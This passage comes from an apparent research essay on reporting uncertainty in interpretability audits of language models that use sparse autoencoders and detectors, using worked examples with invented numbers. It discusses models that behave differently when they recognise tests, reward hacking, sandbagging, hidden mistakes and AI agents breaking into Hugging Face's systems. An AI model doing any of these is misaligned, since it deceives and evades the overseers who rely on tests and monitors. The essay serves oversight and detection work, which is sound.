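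The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 defines what it counts more exactly. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects a state, such as awareness of being tested, to a concrete choice. For awareness of being tested, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three other recent Claude models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card's wording leaves the true prevalence unclear, and that it offers little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour. Sampling error could matter too, because a 95% interval for the gap between 43% and 36% includes zero unless each percentage comes from at least about 370 independent transcripts.

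*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes an earlier audit that estimated an effect on behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognized them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, the misalignment rate rose to roughly 8%.

Anthropic also uses tools that turn activations directly into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it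 was being tested but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present these as case studies and support them with independent methods.

PMF analysts also use independent evidence when a solution is uncertain. Brown and colleagues fitted three factors to only 53 samples of sewer water from Milwaukee, and the metals factor had a match in fewer than 90% of bootstrap resamples. They still considered the solution interpretable, partly because it agreed very well with the results of chemical mass balance, a separate method.

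In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term goal of fully decomposing models. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and safety work needs help now. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output may catch less. Tools that translate internal activity into text are proving more tractable, and Anthropic already bases some production monitors on them, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

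Outside auditors may have no activations to study. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, spent six days on site and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. METR could not query the main model involved. An audit report should therefore begin by stating what access the auditors had.

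### A finding that needs a new name

The rest of this example is invented, including every number. Auditors have drafted the sentence "Feature 4,512 represents the model's suspicion that it is under test, and it fires on 3% of these prompts." They also believe the feature makes the model refuse harmful requests. They chose the feature using one set of prompts and measured its effect on another.

| Check | Result for feature 4,512 |
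|---|---|
| Dictionary of 16,384 features | Fires on 3% of 1,000 prompts |
| Dictionary of 65,536 features | Two narrower features, at least one of which fires on 2.6% |
| Dictionary of 262,144 features | No close match |
| Eight SAEs with new seeds and new text | Match in seven (interval 47% to nearly 100%) |
| Displacement, 10% limit | 20 degrees in random directions, 55 degrees towards "exam question" |
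| Best label in 100 resamples | "Suspicion of being tested" 70 times, "exam question" 27, others 3 |
| Detection score, five draws of passages | 0.80 on average (0.74 to 0.86) |
| Ablation on new prompts | Compliance with harmful requests rises by 6 points (1 to 11) |

The standard interval for the firing rate was 2% to 4%. The auditors widen it to about 1% to 5% to account for two more sources of uncertainty. The 1,000 prompts came from 100 templates, with an intraclass correlation of 0.3, and the firing rate had a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points across the eight SAEs that contain the feature (the original and its seven matches). The auditors report the match rate, seven out of eight, alongside the wider interval.

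The displacement test and the labels both cast doubt on the word "suspicion", so the auditors write 100 prompts that look like tests of the model but mention no exam, and 100 in which a student asks for help with an ordinary exam question. The feature fires on 22 of the first group and 35 of the second. Because it responds to both kinds, the auditors drop the name and refer to the feature by number. The name had a high detection score despite being wrong, because a label can separate the feature's passages from random text without being the best description of them.

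The ablation result doesn't depend on the feature's name. The auditors also ablated 20 random features of similar strength, and none raised compliance by more than 3 points, so general damage to the activations is unlikely to explain the effect. But they can no longer claim that the model complies more because it has stopped suspecting a test.

The missing match in the largest dictionary is harder to deal with. Brown and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which four factors give a stable solution that fits badly and five give a good fit with frequent swaps. They consider it wrong to publish either solution alone, and recommend reporting both, along with how the extra factor changes the results. The auditors can do the same with their dictionaries. Their final wording is:

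> Feature 4,512 responds both to prompts that look like tests of the model and to ordinary exam questions. It fired on 3% of our prompts (95% interval 1% to 5%, allowing for prompt templates and retraining). Seven of eight SAEs trained from new seeds on new text contained a close match (95% interval 47% to nearly 100%). A dictionary four times as large split the feature in two, and one sixteen times as large had no close match. Removing the feature made the model 6 percentage points more likely to comply with harmful requests (95% interval 1 to 11), and we do not know why.

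Some of these results describe the data already collected, and others predict what a new audit would find. Brown and colleagues draw this distinction for PMF. Displacement analyses the measurements as they are, while the bootstrap also estimates what might happen next year if a few key samples did not occur. Similarly, the auditors' displacement angles apply to the activations they collected, and the match rate predicts what other auditors would get if they trained a new SAE the same way.

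### A finding that fails

In another example with invented numbers, the same auditors look for a feature that makes the model hide its mistakes. They ablate each of the 16,384 features on 200 prompts. Removing feature 9,310 has the largest effect, cutting the share of answers that hide a mistake by 8 percentage points. The standard error is 2 points, so the largest of 16,384 measured effects would be about this big by chance even if no feature had any effect.

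On 200 new prompts, the effect is 1 point, with an interval from −3 to 5. Only one of eight new SAEs contains a matching feature. The displacement test gives no usable angle because the loss falls below the control's as soon as the auditors tilt the feature. This suggests that the original SAE had not reached its best solution.

The auditors should not publish the 8 points, but they should report the search, because readers need to know how many candidates failed. Writing that they "found no evidence that the model hides its mistakes" would also be misleading, because readers may take this as reassurance, and how reassuring it is depends on what the search could have found.

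With a standard error of 2 points, the test on new prompts had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 6 points. That assumes the SAE had learned the relevant feature. To check this, the auditors plant 20 artificial features of similar rarity in the activations and train a new SAE, which recovers nine of them. They can then write:

> We searched 16,384 features for one that makes the model hide its mistakes. Removing the strongest candidate reduced the rate of answers that hid a mistake by 8 percentage points on the prompts we used for the search, but by only 1 point on new prompts (−3 to 5). One of eight retrained SAEs contained a match. We therefore do not report this feature as a finding. Our test would probably have detected an effect of 6 points or more if the SAE had learned the feature. But the SAE recovered only 9 of 20 planted features of similar rarity, so we cannot rule out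 that the model has such a feature.

### What to report, and what it costs

Brown and colleagues listed items to report because published PMF analyses often left out details that readers need to evaluate or reproduce them. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a reporting checklist for automatic label scores and a stability check to run before attributing score differences to SAE design. In their comparison on Pythia-160M, two designs differed by 0.44 standard deviations in simulation scores but by only 0.01 in fuzzing scores. Depending on the score used, a researcher could conclude that one design was easier to interpret or that there was no difference.

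The table combines the two sets of concerns for an audit that uses SAEs. The SAE versions of the PMF items are inferences. The row on labels covers both the choices that van der Ben and colleagues varied in their experiments and the scorer, which they kept fixed. The rows on access, ablation and the extent of the search are additions.

| What to report | PMF counterpart | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
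| Access to the model, and which version the auditors studied | None | None |
| Layer, SAE design, training text, L0 and any stabilizing constraint | Treatment of data, use of constraints | None |
| Reconstruction error at each dictionary size | Q for each number of factors | One training run per size |
| Kinds of text that the SAE reconstructs unusually badly | Species or samples with a high share of Q | A few runs of the model |
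| Reappearance rate, number of SAEs, matching rule, and whether seed or text changed | Number of resamples and share of factors matched | One training run per SAE |
| Displacement angles, limits, directions tried, swaps and falls in loss | Intervals, swaps and falls in Q | About 20 short retraining runs |
| Label scores over several draws, with the text collection, explainer, scorer and wording | None | Calls to a language model |
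| Ablation effect on new prompts, with its interval and random controls | None | Two runs of the model per prompt and feature |
| Number of features, layers and methods searched | None | None |
| Results that failed or conflicted | Both solutions when neither is conclusive | None |

Most of these items take little compute. Reappearance rates take the most, because every extra SAE requires a full training run. Measuring displacement may take less compute than training one SAE from a new seed, if short retraining runs are long enough.

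Auditors should therefore start with the checks that don't require retraining an SAE. The test on new prompts would have eliminated feature 9,310 before anyone trained another SAE. Five draws of passages and 200 contrasting prompts would have exposed the naming problem with feature 4,512 just as early. Retraining is worthwhile only when a finding has passed these checks and the auditors plan to claim that it would also appear in other SAEs.

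The list by Brown and colleagues also includes cases where analysts shouldn't calculate intervals. They shouldn't calculate any if they have replaced measurements below the detection limit with a fixed fraction of that limit, and they shouldn't use displacement if Q differs from its expected value by a factor of ten or more. An SAE audit needs similar rules. Auditors should not give an ordinary interval for an effect measured on the prompts they used to choose the feature, or give a displacement angle if the loss fell below the control's.

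### When a detector is enough

Much of this work may be unnecessary if auditors only want to know whether a model is doing something wrong. They can train a detector on the model's activations and measure its error rates on held-out cases. If two detectors both catch 90% of those cases with few false alarms, auditors can use either one, even if the detectors use quite different directions. For example, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model games the test instead of doing the task. Such a probe doesn't require a list of the model's features.

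Nanda and colleagues describe a research programme close to this view. Their team at Google DeepMind has turned from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific problems and measuring the results. The Sonnet 4.5 audit fits this approach, because the rise from 0% to 8% is a measured effect of one direction, whether or not the model has a unique dictionary.

A detector also provides a simple way to put an interval on a rate. If it catches a share $s$ of real cases and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, and it flags a share $r$ of all transcripts, then the true share is

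$$\pi = \frac{r-f}{s-f}.$$

Suppose that a detector flags 43% of transcripts, catches 90% of real cases and has a false-alarm rate of 20% (all invented figures). The true share of real cases is then about 33%. If the auditors estimated the false-alarm rate from 100 negative cases, the interval for that rate runs from 13% to 29%, so the true share could be between about 23% and 39%. With 2,300 transcripts, sampling error in the 43% adds little to this range. Adding validation cases would therefore improve the estimate far more than adding transcripts.

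Cases with known answers are hard to find. People can check whether a transcript contains reward hacking, but they can't check whether a model internally represented a prompt as a test. A detector trained on test-like prompts might respond to exams instead, and it would still pass a validation set with the same flaw. A unique decomposition wouldn't solve this, because auditors would still have to name the right feature.

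### When the decomposition matters

Auditors often want to explain a model's behaviour as well as detect it, and the explanation depends on how they divide the model into parts. Méloux and colleagues point out that several incompatible circuits can satisfy the usual criteria equally well. They recommend reporting circuits with measures of stability and examining how much the circuits that fit the evidence differ from one another.

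Researchers disagree about even the basic unit of explanation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and can study a network's own neurons directly. In an image model with ordinary architectural improvements, people could easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer, compared with almost none in the original version. If the hypothesis is right, it would remove much of the rotational ambiguity, because the network's neurons are fixed and a second training run on the same model can't rearrange them. Auditors would still need intervals for the neurons' labels and effects.

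A claim that a feature is absent depends on the decomposition. A dictionary may lack a feature for hiding mistakes because the dictionary is too small, the feature is rare, or a more specific feature has absorbed it. A claim that a behaviour is absent is easier to support. If a detector catches a share $s$ of cases and flags none of $n$ independent transcripts, the 95% upper limit on the behaviour's true rate is about $3/(ns)$. For 2,300 transcripts, that is 0.14% if the detector catches 90% of cases and 2.6% if it catches only 5%. Anthropic reports in its September card that monitoring found no instances of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) or long-horizon strategic deception. The strength of that result also depends on what share of such cases the monitoring would have caught.

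| Claim | Does it depend on the decomposition? |
|---|---|
| "This transcript probably contains reward hacking" | No, if the detector's error rates are known |
| "Removing this direction raises compliance by 6 points" | No, because the claim specifies the direction |
| "The model suspected a test in 43% of transcripts" | Not necessarily, but it needs validation cases in which the suspicion is known |
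| "Suspicion and exam questions are separate features" | Yes |
| "The model refused because it suspected a test" | Yes, if the evidence is a feature or circuit |
| "The model has no feature for hiding mistakes" | Yes |

The current priorities of Anthropic's team require both kinds of claim. Lindsey lists monitoring for misalignment that models do not put into words, which needs a validated detector, and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, which needs an explanation. Moving away from full decomposition makes uniqueness less important for monitoring, but no less important for finding root causes.

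Auditors can report a cause without a unique dictionary if the conclusion is the same in every dictionary that fits about equally well. They could remove the features most closely related to test-like prompts in each of several SAEs, and separately remove the signs of a test from the prompts. If removing the features raised compliance about as much as editing the prompts did, whichever SAE was used, the explanation would not depend on the choice of dictionary. The Baltimore air study similarly estimated each source's share of a pollutant, a quantity that can stay fixed even when the source profiles are not unique.
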